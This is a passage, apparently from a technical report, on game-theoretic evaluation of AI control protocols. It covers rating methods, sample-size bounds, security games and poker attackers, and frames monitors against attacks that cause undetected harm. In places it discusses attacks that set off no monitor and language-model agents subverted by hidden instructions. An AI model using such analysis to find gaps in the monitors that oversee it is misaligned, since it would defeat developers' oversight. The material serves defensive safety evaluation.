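Real games usually contain some of each. Wellman and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues found that popular two-player games are shaped like a spinning top, with cycles common among mediocre strategies and rarer among stronger ones. The running example doesn't have this shape, since both of its protocols and its two best attacks form a cycle. In a monitoring game that did, a developer could expect one protocol to prove best eventually.

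### What a single rating hides

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player $i$ one rating $r_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}} .$$

Elo can be applied here by treating each simulated run as a match, which the attack wins if it causes undetected harm. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings stop changing when each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. In the cyclic table, the three protocols have equal totals, and so do the three attacks. The protocols therefore all get the same rating, and the attacks all get a rating 147 points lower. With these ratings, the predicted loss is 0.3 in all nine cells, although the true value is 0.1 or 0.5 in six of them.

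The same thing happens with real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs and looked at three of them: a version of AlphaGo with only a value network (which judges positions), a version with only a policy network (which suggests moves), and an older program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70 percent of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60 percent. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended rating, which gives each program two extra numbers to represent a cycle, predicted the right favourite in all three.

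Elo and plain averages also depend on how many copies of each opponent are in the table. Suppose an attacker's oracle finds X twice, in versions that look different but do the same thing. With X counted twice, P's average loss falls to 0.25, Q's rises to 0.35, and R's stays at 0.3. P now looks like the best protocol, although the threat has not changed. Anyone who can add entries to an evaluation can exploit this. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings* that people could inflate a language model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users submit the test prompts, by sending in many similar prompts that the model handles well.

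### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to solve the problem of copies. It scores each strategy by its expected result against the opponent's equilibrium mixture, rather than its average result against all opponents. In the cyclic table, all three protocols score 0.3. If X appears twice, the equilibrium splits X's probability of one third between the two copies, and the scores stay at 0.3.

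Any split between the copies would be an equilibrium, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. It chooses the one with maximum entropy, which is roughly the one that spreads probability most evenly. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a zero-sum game has exactly one such equilibrium.

"Re-evaluating Evaluation" applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. On the plain average, several programs beat the human. With Nash averaging, the human tied with the best programs, because the equilibrium put more weight on games that tested skills the programs of the time lacked. A test set of attacks can likewise favor the defender if it consists mostly of attacks that the developer already knows how to stop.

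For a safety decision, the most important limit of Nash averaging is that a protocol's score isn't its worst-case loss. The score measures how well a protocol does against one particular mixture of attacks, and the attacker can switch to another once the defender stops mixing protocols. In the running example, D1 and D2 both score 0.486 because the equilibrium uses both, but used alone, D1 has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and D2 of 0.7.

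The scores can also jump. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three players start in a pure cycle, and a growing ladder component gradually favours the first one. Up to a certain point, all three tie on Nash average. An arbitrarily small further change then puts all the equilibrium's weight on the first player, and the second player's score drops from 0 to −1.5 in log-odds, or about an 18 percent chance of beating the first player. The value of a game cannot jump like this, because it changes by at most $\epsilon$ if no payoff changes by more than $\epsilon$. The worst-case loss is therefore a steadier basis for a safety claim than a ranking of protocols.

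*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data, and that a method that ignores copies of tasks leaves no way to give important tasks extra weight. In a table of attacks, it is reasonable to rely on only the few columns that a competent attacker would use. The payoffs should reflect each attack's importance, so if one attack does twice as much damage as another when it succeeds, the developer can double the losses recorded for it.

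Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't cover cases in which false alarms hurt both sides. The deviation ratings of Marris and colleagues work for any number of players and any payoffs, and adding copies of a strategy still doesn't change the ratings. They use a looser kind of equilibrium, in which a shared random device may coordinate the players and no player gains by ignoring it and always playing the same strategy. A strategy's rating is the change in a player's payoff from switching to it permanently, which is at most zero at an equilibrium. A short series of linear programs computes the ratings, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is believed to be intractable for general games.

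### α-Rank

α-Rank, which Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, introduced, asks a different question: if both sides kept adapting, how much of the time would they spend on each strategy? It imagines one group of defenders who all use the same protocol and one group of attackers who all use the same attack. Now and then, a single member of one group tries something else. The new strategy then either spreads through the whole group or dies out, and the probability that it spreads is

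$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha \Delta}}{1 - e^{-g \alpha \Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much the new strategy improves the payoff, $g$ is the size of the group, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the group favours better strategies. When $\alpha$ is large, nearly every improvement spreads and nearly every change for the worse dies out. The score of a protocol–attack pair is the share of time the process spends there in the long run.

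In the running example, each of the six pairs leads to at least one other. From D1 and A2, for instance, the defender can only improve by moving to D2, after which the attacker can improve by moving to either A1 or A3. Solving for the long-run shares with very large $\alpha$ gives the following, with the equilibrium for comparison:

| | D1 | D2 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.429 | 0.571 |
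| α-Rank | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.107 | 0.429 | 0.464 |

The dominated attack A1 gets a positive α-Rank share because it does better than A2 against D2, so the process sometimes passes through it. A developer should not use the α-Rank shares as probabilities for choosing between defences, because playing D1 with probability 0.571 gives a worst-case loss of 0.529, compared with 0.486 at the equilibrium.

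Omidshafiei and colleagues say that their method, α-Rank, describes which strategies would persist and does not prescribe how to play. In their example, a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, the three moves have equilibrium probabilities of 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. α-Rank gives each move a weight of 1/3, because each can still displace another.

α-Rank is useful for describing and sorting a large population. Omidshafiei and colleagues ranked 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero from different stages of its training. The last snapshot came first, with a score of 0.39, but one from 86 percent of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of three later ones. α-Rank also works for games that aren't zero-sum. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (Koliou and Vouros, 2025) uses it to compare styles of play for agents that cooperate on a graph-colouring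 puzzle.

The result depends on $\alpha$, so users raise it step by step until the ranking stops changing. At high values, only the direction of each improvement matters, not its size, so where two payoffs are close, a small error can reverse the direction and change the ranking. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) proves that the number of runs sufficient for an exact ranking grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap between two payoffs that the method compares. The smallest gap in the running example is 0.2, and by the paper's formula about 310 runs per cell are enough to get every direction right with 95 percent confidence. If one gap were 0.01, the formula would give about 123,000. No procedure can be sure of resolving an exact tie in finite time, so the paper also shows how to turn the remaining uncertainty about payoffs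 into a range for each strategy's score.

### Spurious equilibria

Noise causes a similar problem for an equilibrium. Suppose the developer runs D2 against A3 only 20 times. The true loss is 0.7, but an estimate from 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.1, so an estimate of 0.6 would not be unusual. If the other five estimates are exact, the equilibrium calculated from the table changes to using D1 with probability 2/3, with an estimated loss of 0.467. The true worst-case loss of that mixture is 0.5, because A3 is more harmful than estimated.

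This mixture, together with the attacker's matching one, is a spurious equilibrium: an equilibrium of the estimated game that is not an equilibrium of the true game. Wellman and colleagues looked for them in 100 randomly generated auction games, testing each of 27 combinations of pure strategies. With 100 runs per combination they found many spurious equilibria, and the number fell steadily as they increased the runs to 1,000. (They allowed a margin of error when deciding what counted as an equilibrium, and used 10,000 runs to establish the truth.)

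With mixed strategies, almost every estimated equilibrium is slightly off, so it is more useful to ask how far off it can be. An $\epsilon$-equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove that if every estimated payoff is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, then

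- every equilibrium of the true game is a $2\epsilon$-equilibrium of the estimated game, and
- every $2\epsilon$-equilibrium of the estimated game is a $4\epsilon$-equilibrium of the true game.

The proof bounds the error in a player's gain from switching strategies, which is the payoff after the switch minus the payoff before it. Each payoff can be wrong by at most $\epsilon$, so the gain can be wrong by at most $2\epsilon$. At a true equilibrium a player gains nothing by switching, and therefore gains at most $2\epsilon$ in the estimated game. Going back to the true game adds at most another $2\epsilon$. The same bounds hold for mixed strategies, since a weighted average of errors can't exceed the largest one. By the same reasoning, an exact equilibrium of the estimated game is a $2\epsilon$-equilibrium of the true one, which *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*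 (2018) states as a lemma.

A defender who cares only about the worst case can do better than these figures. For any fixed mixture $x$, the expected loss against each attack is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, so the largest of those losses is too:

$$\left| \widehat{W}(x) - W(x) \right| \le \epsilon ,$$

where $\widehat{W}(x)$ is the worst-case loss in the estimated table and $W(x)$ is the true one over the same attacks. If the table gives 0.467 and every entry is within 0.1, the true figure is at most 0.567.

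### How many runs are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed for a chosen accuracy. Suppose the table has $N$ payoffs, each run's result lies in a range of width $c$, and the developer accepts a probability $\delta$ that at least one estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$. Then it is enough to run each cell $m$ times, where

$$m \ge \frac{c^2 \ln(2N/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2} .$$

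A table with ten protocols and ten attacks has $N = 100$, and a probability of harm has $c = 1$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 1,659 runs per cell for $\epsilon = 0.05$ and about 41,471 for $\epsilon = 0.01$. The whole table would take about 166,000 runs for $\epsilon = 0.05$ and over four million for $\epsilon = 0.01$.

The number of runs needed per cell grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ but only with the logarithm of $N$. Doubling the table to 200 cells adds 139 runs per cell at $\epsilon = 0.05$. The cells don't have to be independent of each other, as Areyan Viqueria and colleagues note, so a developer can test every protocol and attack on the same random sample of tasks. The bound assumes that $N$ is fixed in advance. If the population is still growing, the developer should set $N$ to the largest size the table might reach, or divide $\delta$ among the rounds.

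Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible results. Bounds that use the variance can be much cheaper when harm is rare. One that Wellman and colleagues give, based on Bennett's inequality, is

$$m \ge 2 \ln\frac{2N}{\delta} \left( \frac{c}{3\epsilon} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2} \right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance in any cell. If no attack succeeds more than 2 percent of the time, $\sigma^2$ is at most 0.0196, and the requirement for $\epsilon = 0.01$ falls from 41,471 runs per cell to about 3,800. But a single cell with a success rate near one half raises it to about 42,000, slightly more than Hoeffding's. The developer usually doesn't know the variance beforehand, and a version of the bound that estimates it from the same runs gets around this.

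Developers can also reduce the variance itself. Wellman and his colleagues did this in a supply-chain game where one simulation took seven hours of computer time. They adjusted each result for how favourable the random customer demand had been in that run, which cut the number of simulations they needed by up to half. A developer could similarly adjust each result for how easy it was to hide an attack in that task.

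Pruning saves runs by no longer sampling cells that can't affect the answer. If the estimates in the running example happen to equal the true values, the developer can conclude that A3 does more harm than A1 against both protocols once the guaranteed margin of error is below 0.1. That takes about 280 runs per cell, after which the developer can drop A1 and spend the remaining runs on A2 and A3. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues sample in stages, prune after each one, and divide the permitted error probability among the stages so that the overall guarantee still holds. In their experiments this often needed far less data than sampling every cell equally, though in the worst case nothing can be pruned.

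The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty from the runs the developer already has. The developer randomly resamples each cell's results with replacement, rebuilds the table, and measures how much a player could gain by leaving the original equilibrium. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of possible errors. Wellman and colleagues tried it on a small auction game with 20 runs per cell. The variance-based bound guaranteed only that every payoff was within about 5.6 of its true value, which was too loose to be useful at that game's scale. The bootstrap put the possible gain from switching below 0.72 with 95 percent confidence, and the true gain was 0.01.

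Unlike the other methods, the bootstrap has no guarantee for a finite sample. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be far too optimistic when the data are skewed or contain outliers, and they would not choose it for applications that need high certainty. Data on rare but serious harm are of this kind. If an attack succeeds in one run out of a thousand and the developer's 200 runs contain no success, every resampled table will also contain none, and the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty for that cell will be zero.

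### When no attack succeeds

A cell with no successes still has a useful upper bound. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no success in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 300 runs without a success, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. After 3,000, the limit is 0.1 percent, which would still allow a thousand successes in a million attempts. To support a limit of one in a million, the developer would need three million clean runs.

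The rule applies to one cell. For the limits on all 100 cells of a table to hold together with 95 percent confidence, each limit needs an error probability of 0.0005, and the limit for a cell with no successes becomes about $7.6/n$. The runs must also use tasks similar to those the system will face in use, since 3,000 clean runs on easy tasks are weak evidence about hard ones.

### Scoring the best attacker

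Suppose a developer tests 20 attacks against the final defence, 100 runs each, and reports the success rate of the best one. If every attack has a true success rate of 10 percent, the best of the 20 will on average have a measured rate of about 16 percent. The estimate is biased upwards because which attack comes out best depends partly on luck.

For a single defence, this bias is on the safe side because it exaggerates the harm, but it can make comparisons misleading. A protocol tested against 200 attacks will look worse than an equally good one tested against 20, even if the extra attacks are no better. If the developer tests several protocols and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss, the bias reverses and the chosen protocol looks safer than it is. Solving an estimated table involves both kinds of selection, because the defender's mixture favours cells where chance made the estimated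 loss too low, while the attacker's favours cells where chance made it too high.

The usual remedy is to choose the strategies on one set of runs and score them on another. The fresh runs give an unbiased estimate for the chosen attack, but that attack may not be the most harmful one, so its fresh score is on average at or below the true worst-case loss for the attacks in the table. Its original score is on average at or above that loss. If the defender's mixture was fixed before either set of runs, reporting both scores shows roughly how much the selection matters. The Hoeffding bound avoids the problem because it covers every cell at once, so it remains valid whichever cells the developer picks afterwards.

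## What has the method achieved in security games?

In a security game, a defender has too few guards, checkpoints or inspections to cover everything, and an opponent studies the defender's routine before choosing where to strike. The defender usually randomises the routine to make it hard to predict. Security staff at Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard have used schedules calculated from such games. Security games resemble monitoring an AI system more closely than the other games researchers have solved with double oracle, because the two sides have different options and the defender can inspect only a fraction of what happens. However, nearly all the measured results are losses inside a model of the contest, not counts of real attacks stopped.

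### Checkpoints on a road map

After the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, the city's police began to set up a limited number of inspection checkpoints. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011), in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, modeled the placement of these checkpoints as a zero-sum game. The attacker chooses a route from the coast to a target, and the defender places checkpoints on $k$ roads. If the route passes a checkpoint, the attacker gets nothing. Otherwise, the attacker gains the value of the target and the defender loses the same amount. On a map of southern Mumbai with 252 intersections and four checkpoints, the attacker has at least $10^{12}$ routes and the defender about $10^{10}$ placements, too many to list in a table.

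Both oracles were exact. Each solved an integer program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no choices such as whether to block a particular road. The paper proves that both problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, but these cases could still be solved. The 252-intersection map took 17 seconds with one checkpoint and nine and a half hours with four.

The exact solution showed that an earlier shortcut could fail badly. The shortcut assigned each road a probability of having a checkpoint and estimated the chance of catching an attacker by adding the probabilities along the route. This counts an attacker twice when two checkpoints are placed on its route at the same time. In one small example, three parallel roads lead to a target worth 1, a single road continues to a target worth 2, and the defender has two checkpoints. The shortcut estimates a loss of 0.4,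 but by Jain and colleagues' general formula, its plan has a worst-case loss of at least 0.53, while the best possible plan loses 0.44. The shortcut's error can be made arbitrarily large by raising the value of the second target. On real street maps with targets worth 500 on average, its plans were suboptimal in at least 90 percent of trials and lost, on average, over 200 more than the best plan. A developer who adds up the detection rates of two AI monitors makes the same mistake if both tend to catch the same attacks.

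Two years later, Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, cut the nine and a half hours to 31 seconds. Their program first tries a quick, approximate search for a better strategy, and runs the exact oracle only if the quick search finds nothing. On test graphs it needed the exact attacker oracle in about 16 percent of rounds and the exact defender oracle in under 2 percent. The loop still can't stop until both exact oracles fail to find an improvement, so the guarantee survives. The program could handle the whole of Mumbai, with 9,503 intersections and 20,416 roads. With eight targets, it took 27 seconds for one checkpoint, two hours for five and about two minutes for ten. (The middle case is the hardest because the defender has enough checkpoints to matter but not enough to cover the important roads.)

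An AI developer could also use low-compute searches for most rounds and run a high-compute search only when deciding whether to stop. But the high-compute search would still be approximate, so the developer would not get the same guarantee.

Double oracle works well on road maps partly because good plans are simple. *Layered Graph Security Games* (2024), which covers a broad family of patrol and pursuit problems, finds that equilibria in practical cases use relatively few of the enormous number of possible paths. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* notes that solvers can still take days or more when the inputs vary, and the inputs to a control protocol would change with every new model or kind of task.

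### Choosing which alerts to investigate

The closest analogue of an AI monitoring scheme with measured results comes from computer security. Detection software raises far more alerts than analysts have time to read, and most of the alerts are false. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) asked which alerts analysts should investigate if the attacker knows how they choose.

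The game runs in half-hour periods. Normal activity raises some false alerts. The attacker sees these, along with everything left over from earlier periods, and launches attacks that fit within its budget. The attacks raise more alerts, which mix with the false ones. The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting. It decides how many of each type to investigate within its own budget, and picks at random within each type. Investigating any one of an attack's alerts exposes the attack. An unexposed attack causes a loss that depends on the type of attack.

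Suppose $N$ alerts of one type are waiting, an attack caused $S$ of them, and the defender investigates $n$. The attack escapes if all $n$ come from the other $N - S$, which has probability

$$\binom{N-S}{n} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n} .$$

If an attack raises several types of alert, its overall probability of escape is the product of the escape probabilities for each type. If an attack causes 2 of 100 waiting alerts and the defender investigates 20, the attack escapes with probability $(80 \times 79)/(100 \times 99)$, or about 0.64.

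The attacker in this game sees the whole state of the system, including which alerts its own attacks raised and which alerts the defender has already investigated. It also knows the defender's mixed strategy, but not which strategy the defender currently draws from it, because the defender can draw after the alerts arrive. Real attackers may know less, which can only help the defender because the game is zero-sum.

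#### Why a fixed ranking fails

Security teams often rank alert types by seriousness and work down the list until they run out of time. An attacker who knows the ranking can pick an attack whose alerts rank too low for anyone to reach.

Suppose there are two types of alert, each with ten false alerts per period, and the defender can investigate ten alerts per period. If it always starts with type 1, it never reaches type 2, so an attack that raises one type 2 alert always escapes. If it instead investigates five of each type, an attack that raises one alert of either type is among eleven similar alerts, of which the defender investigates five, so it escapes with probability 6/11, or about 0.55. This reduces the defender's worst-case loss by almost half without any extra work.

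A fixed ranking also ignores how many alerts of each type arrive that day. If an attack tends to raise two types of alert and one is rare that day, the defender can catch it by reading the rare ones, which uses little of the budget. The strategies of Tong and colleagues can do this because they allocate the budget according to the day's counts.

#### The two learned oracles

A strategy in this game has to specify what to do for every possible combination of counts. Tong and colleagues used double oracle with reinforcement learning for both oracles. Each oracle trains two small neural networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. The critic learns from simulated play, and the actor then shifts toward actions the critic rates higher.

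This kind of training needs actions that vary smoothly, but attacks and investigations come in whole numbers. The defender's actor therefore outputs the share of the budget to spend on each alert type. The attacker's actor outputs the probability of launching each attack, scaled so that the expected cost fits the budget. The attacker may sometimes overspend, which makes it slightly stronger than intended.

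There are infinitely many possible strategies, so the loop was not guaranteed to stop. In practice it stopped in fewer than 15 rounds, and usually in fewer than 10.

#### What the experiments found

Tong and colleagues tested the method on recorded network traffic and on credit card transactions. They replayed known attacks through detection software to learn which alerts each attack raises, and estimated the rate of false alerts from normal activity.

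| | Network intrusion | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Attack types | 7 | 3 |
| Alert types | 7 | 3 |
| False alerts per half hour | 91,800 | 96 |
| Alerts the defender can investigate | 500 to 1,500 | 10 to 30 |

In the intrusion test, the defender reads at most 1.6 percent of the false alerts, but can still catch some attacks reliably because attacks differ greatly in how many alerts they raise. One type raises 1,230 alerts of a kind that normally has 7,200 false ones, so reading just 20 of that kind catches it about 96 percent of the time. Another raises only 6 alerts among 1,600 false ones, and reading 20 of those catches it about 7 percent of the time. A good strategy uses most of the defender's reading capacity on the attacks that raise few alerts.

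The researchers trained a separate attacker against each defence and measured the resulting loss. In the intrusion test, the learned strategy did about 50 percent better than spreading the budget evenly over the alert types. The even spread did much better than the expert priority ranking built into the detection software, so ranking alerts can be worse than not ranking them when the attacker adapts.

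In the fraud test, the learned strategy typically beat the alternatives by at least 25 percent. Two of the alternatives were earlier game-theoretic methods, which sometimes did worse than the even spread. Both methods fix their priorities before seeing the alerts and plan for one period at a time, while the attacker adapts from period to period.

A defender rarely knows its opponent's budget, which limits how many attacks the opponent can make. Tong and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the defender a wrong estimate of the budget, for example when the real budget was half or one and a half times the estimate. The defender's loss was about 5 percent higher in the intrusion test and less than 10 percent higher in the fraud test than if it had known the true budget. Overestimating the budget was slightly better than underestimating it in the intrusion test but slightly worse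 in the fraud test, so the experiments don't show which error is better in general.

In the fraud test, one of the earlier methods did better than the more cautious learned strategy against a greedy attacker, which chooses the attacks with the highest immediate payoff. The margin was 8 percent with a small investigation budget and 13 percent with a large one. With the large budget, however, an attacker who planned properly could make the earlier method's result almost 18 percent worse. A developer choosing between the two would have to decide how much performance against simple attackers to give up for protection against clever ones.

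These are good results, but the attacker used to measure the final loss came from the same learning procedure as the attackers in the population. It did more damage than the greedy attacker and one that spread its budget evenly, but those are fairly weak baselines. If the procedure tends to miss some pattern of attack, it would miss it in both training and testing, and the reported losses would be too low.

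### When the learned oracle is too weak

Learned oracles have done much worse on large road networks. In *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*, Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025) compared PSRO with a method that trains no best responses. It adjusts both players' strategies directly, by gradient descent on a loss function designed to be minimised at an equilibrium. A neural network builds the attacker's route one intersection at a time, which avoids listing every route.

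The largest test had 10,000 intersections, 31,660 roads and one checkpoint. Twenty rounds of PSRO took about two weeks, while the rival method took four days. The researchers could not calculate how far either result was from equilibrium, because that requires finding the best route among too many to list. Instead, they played the trained strategies against each other 1,000 times per pairing and included untrained players that chose at random.

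PSRO had learned almost nothing. Every attacker, trained or not, got past its defender about 99 percent of the time, about as often as they got past the untrained defenders. Against the rival method's defender, that method's own attacker succeeded 75.0 percent of the time, the untrained attackers 72.6 and 72.4 percent, and PSRO's attacker 67.6 percent. Testing this defender with PSRO's attacker alone would therefore have made it look safer than it was, and an attacker that picked routes at random would have given a more accurate result.

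The problem lay in the oracle, since PSRO also struggled on a map with only 16 intersections. There the attacker had 92 routes and the defender 121 placements, a table that a linear program can solve exactly. After two million simulated games, PSRO had a gap of 0.48 from equilibrium and had taken 88 minutes. The rival method had a gap of 0.07 after 19 minutes. (Zhuang and colleagues add the two players' shortfalls to get this gap.)

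In the Mumbai game, the exact oracles handled a city of about the same size in 27 seconds with one checkpoint, although the two games differ in their maps and in the limit on route length. They could do so because much is known about routes through networks. For example, if all targets are equally valuable, the optimal strategy spreads the checkpoints evenly over the smallest set of roads that cuts the attacker off. A reinforcement learning program has to discover such a bottleneck by trial and error. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system might cause harm, so a developer would have to rely on a learned oracle and would need evidence that it could find attacks of the relevant kind.

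### Autonomous cyber-defence agents

Researchers working on autonomous defense of computer networks have recently adopted the same methods. In a typical simulator, a defender and an attacker each act at every step. *CyGym* (2025) models this as a game in which neither side sees everything, and solves it with a version of double oracle. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked poorly as the oracle because a single action can involve any subset of the machines on the network. The paper's oracle instead searches for a good combination by changing one part of the action at a time, guided by a learned estimate of each action's value.

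Another difficulty is the time it takes to fill in the payoff table. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) point out that solving the table takes milliseconds, whereas each entry requires many runs of a full simulator. Their program simulates only the entries most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicts the rest with a model trained on all earlier results.

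This is safe to the extent that the missing entries don't matter. A player's gain from switching depends only on how each of its strategies does against the strategies the opponent uses. Suppose each side has 20 strategies and uses 3 of them at equilibrium. Checking that neither side can gain requires $20 \times 3 + 20 \times 3 - 3 \times 3 = 111$ of the 400 entries. A developer who cares only about the defender's worst-case loss needs only the 60 entries that pit the 3 protocols the defender uses against all 20 attacks.

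On three artificial games, Lanier and colleagues got error bounds four to six times tighter than the standard bound, which depends on the worst entry. They also tested the method on *CyGym* and on a new game in which the machines run language-model agents that the attacker can subvert by hiding instructions in the material they read. At the smallest simulation budgets, their method found the least exploitable strategies in both. Exploitability here means the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching to another strategy in the population, so it leaves out attacks that the oracle never found.

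Many defenders are still trained or tested only against scripted attackers. *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025) uses equilibrium calculations to guide training, but shows the defender improving against only one standard scripted attacker. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) trains its defenders against an attacker that switches at random between two scripted behaviours. In *Trident* (2026), a newly trained attacker sharply reduced the scores of existing autonomous defenders, which shows the risk of relying on scripted attackers. The paper does not train attackers and defenders against each other, leaving that to future work.

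### How well does this carry over to AI monitoring?

The defender's side of the alert game carries over well to AI control. Like the defender, an AI developer has a limited budget for investigation and many false alarms, and can estimate the false alarm rate from logs of ordinary work. Tong and colleagues estimated the rate by treating nearly every past alert as false, which is reasonable when attacks are rare.

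The attacker's side is much harder to reproduce. The alert game starts with a list of attack types and the alerts each one raises, which the researchers got from labelled recordings. They removed one of the eight intrusion types because it raised no alerts, so no way of choosing alerts could catch it. That was sensible for a study of alert ranking, but the attacks that set off no monitor may be the most important ones for a control protocol, and nobody has a list of them.

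A good simulator may be missing too. A road map shows which routes exist, and the effect of a checkpoint on them is clear, but computer networks are harder to model. *COHORT* (2026) notes that defenders trained by reinforcement learning are difficult to transfer between environments, and that many defensive agents operate only in abstract simulators. The alert game also assumes that an analyst who opens an attack's alert always recognises the attack, but an expert reading the work of a capable AI system might not. If the expert recognised harm only half the time, the chance of catching the attack under the even split in the example with two alert types would fall from 5/11 to 5/22, and the attack's chance of escaping would rise from 0.55 to 0.77.

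Security games also tend to assume repeated play with losses that average out. In the alert game, an attacker that gets caught tries again in the next period, and the defender minimises a discounted sum of losses in which a loss ten hours from now counts for about 36 percent of an immediate one. This suits card fraud, where a bank can absorb many small losses, but it suits AI control less well if a single successful attack could be disastrous. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of causing undetected harm, the chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts is 87 percent. A developer worried about this should use the probability of any success over the whole deployment in the payoff table, instead of the average loss per task.

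Repeated play also produces data. A bank sees enough fraud to notice and correct errors in its estimates, but an AI developer may see only one real attempt at serious harm, or none. Unlike the Mumbai police, the developer can run the same AI system on the same task thousands of times with instructions to attack. Those runs can fill in the payoff table, but without real attempts to compare them with, the developer can't check whether they resemble what the system would do on its own.

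## How close to the worst case do computed attackers come in poker?

In most large games, a defender's true worst-case loss is unknown, so nobody can tell whether a computed attacker has found the defender's worst weakness. In small versions of poker, researchers can calculate that loss exactly and compare it with what an attacker wins. Poker also resembles monitoring in that each player has information the other lacks, and a player who never randomises becomes predictable. In the tests below, the defender is a poker program and the attacker is the opponent built to beat it.

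### Where the exact answer is known

To calculate a worst-case loss exactly, a computer must go through the whole game and find the attacker's best choice at every decision. For Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues put the time at 30 millionths of a second. The calculation is barely feasible for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and about $10^{14}$ decision points. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. According to Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, the competition version has over $10^{160}$ decision points, which is too many for an exact calculation.

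Most of the strongest hold'em programs came from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) rather than population training. CFR plays through the game repeatedly and, at each decision, records each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *OpenHoldem*). It then chooses actions in proportion to their total regrets, ignoring negative ones. If raising has a total regret of 3, calling 1 and folding −2, the next strategy raises three quarters of the time and calls the rest of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all these strategies approaches an equilibrium. In 2015 the program Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em, using over 900 processor-years of computation and 11 terabytes of storage.

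Researchers have tested population methods mostly on small variants of poker. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) applied their own algorithm to full no-limit hold'em, but among poker games they compared it with PSRO only on Leduc and the even smaller Kuhn poker. They say that training best responses is the bottleneck for methods like PSRO, which typically need hundreds of them. Poker therefore provides much stronger evidence about how good a single computed attacker is than about how well the whole population loop works.

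### Local best response, step by step

Lisý and Bowling designed local best response (LBR) to attack no-limit poker programs without calculating a full best response. LBR uses the program's probability of taking each action with each possible hand, without access to the hand the program holds.

There are 1,326 possible two-card hands. LBR starts by giving equal probability to all that don't include its own cards. Whenever the program acts, LBR multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the program would act that way with that hand, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a strong hand and a weak hand are equally likely, and the program bets 90 percent of the time with the strong hand and 30 percent with the weak one. After a bet, the strong hand has a probability of 0.75.

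LBR then looks one action ahead, assuming that nobody will bet again after its own move. Let $P$ be the chips in the pot, $c$ the amount needed to call, and $w$ the probability that LBR has the better hand at the end. Folding counts as zero, and calling is worth

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c .$$

If LBR raises by $b$, the program may fold. LBR works out the probability $f$ of a fold from the program's strategy, and its own chance $w'$ of beating the hands that don't fold. The raise is worth

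$$U(\text{raise}) = fP + (1-f)\left[ w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b) \right] .$$

For example, suppose the pot holds 100 chips, there is nothing to call, and $w$ is 0.4. Checking (staying in without betting) is worth 40. If a bet of 100 would make the program fold 70 percent of its hands, and LBR would beat the rest 10 percent of the time, betting is worth

$$70 + 0.3\,(0.1 \times 200 - 0.9 \times 100) = 49 ,$$

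so LBR bluffs. If the program would fold only half its hands, and LBR would beat the rest 20 percent of the time, betting is worth 30 and LBR checks. LBR plays many thousands of hands in this way, and its average winnings are the result of the test.

### Why any legal attacker gives a lower bound

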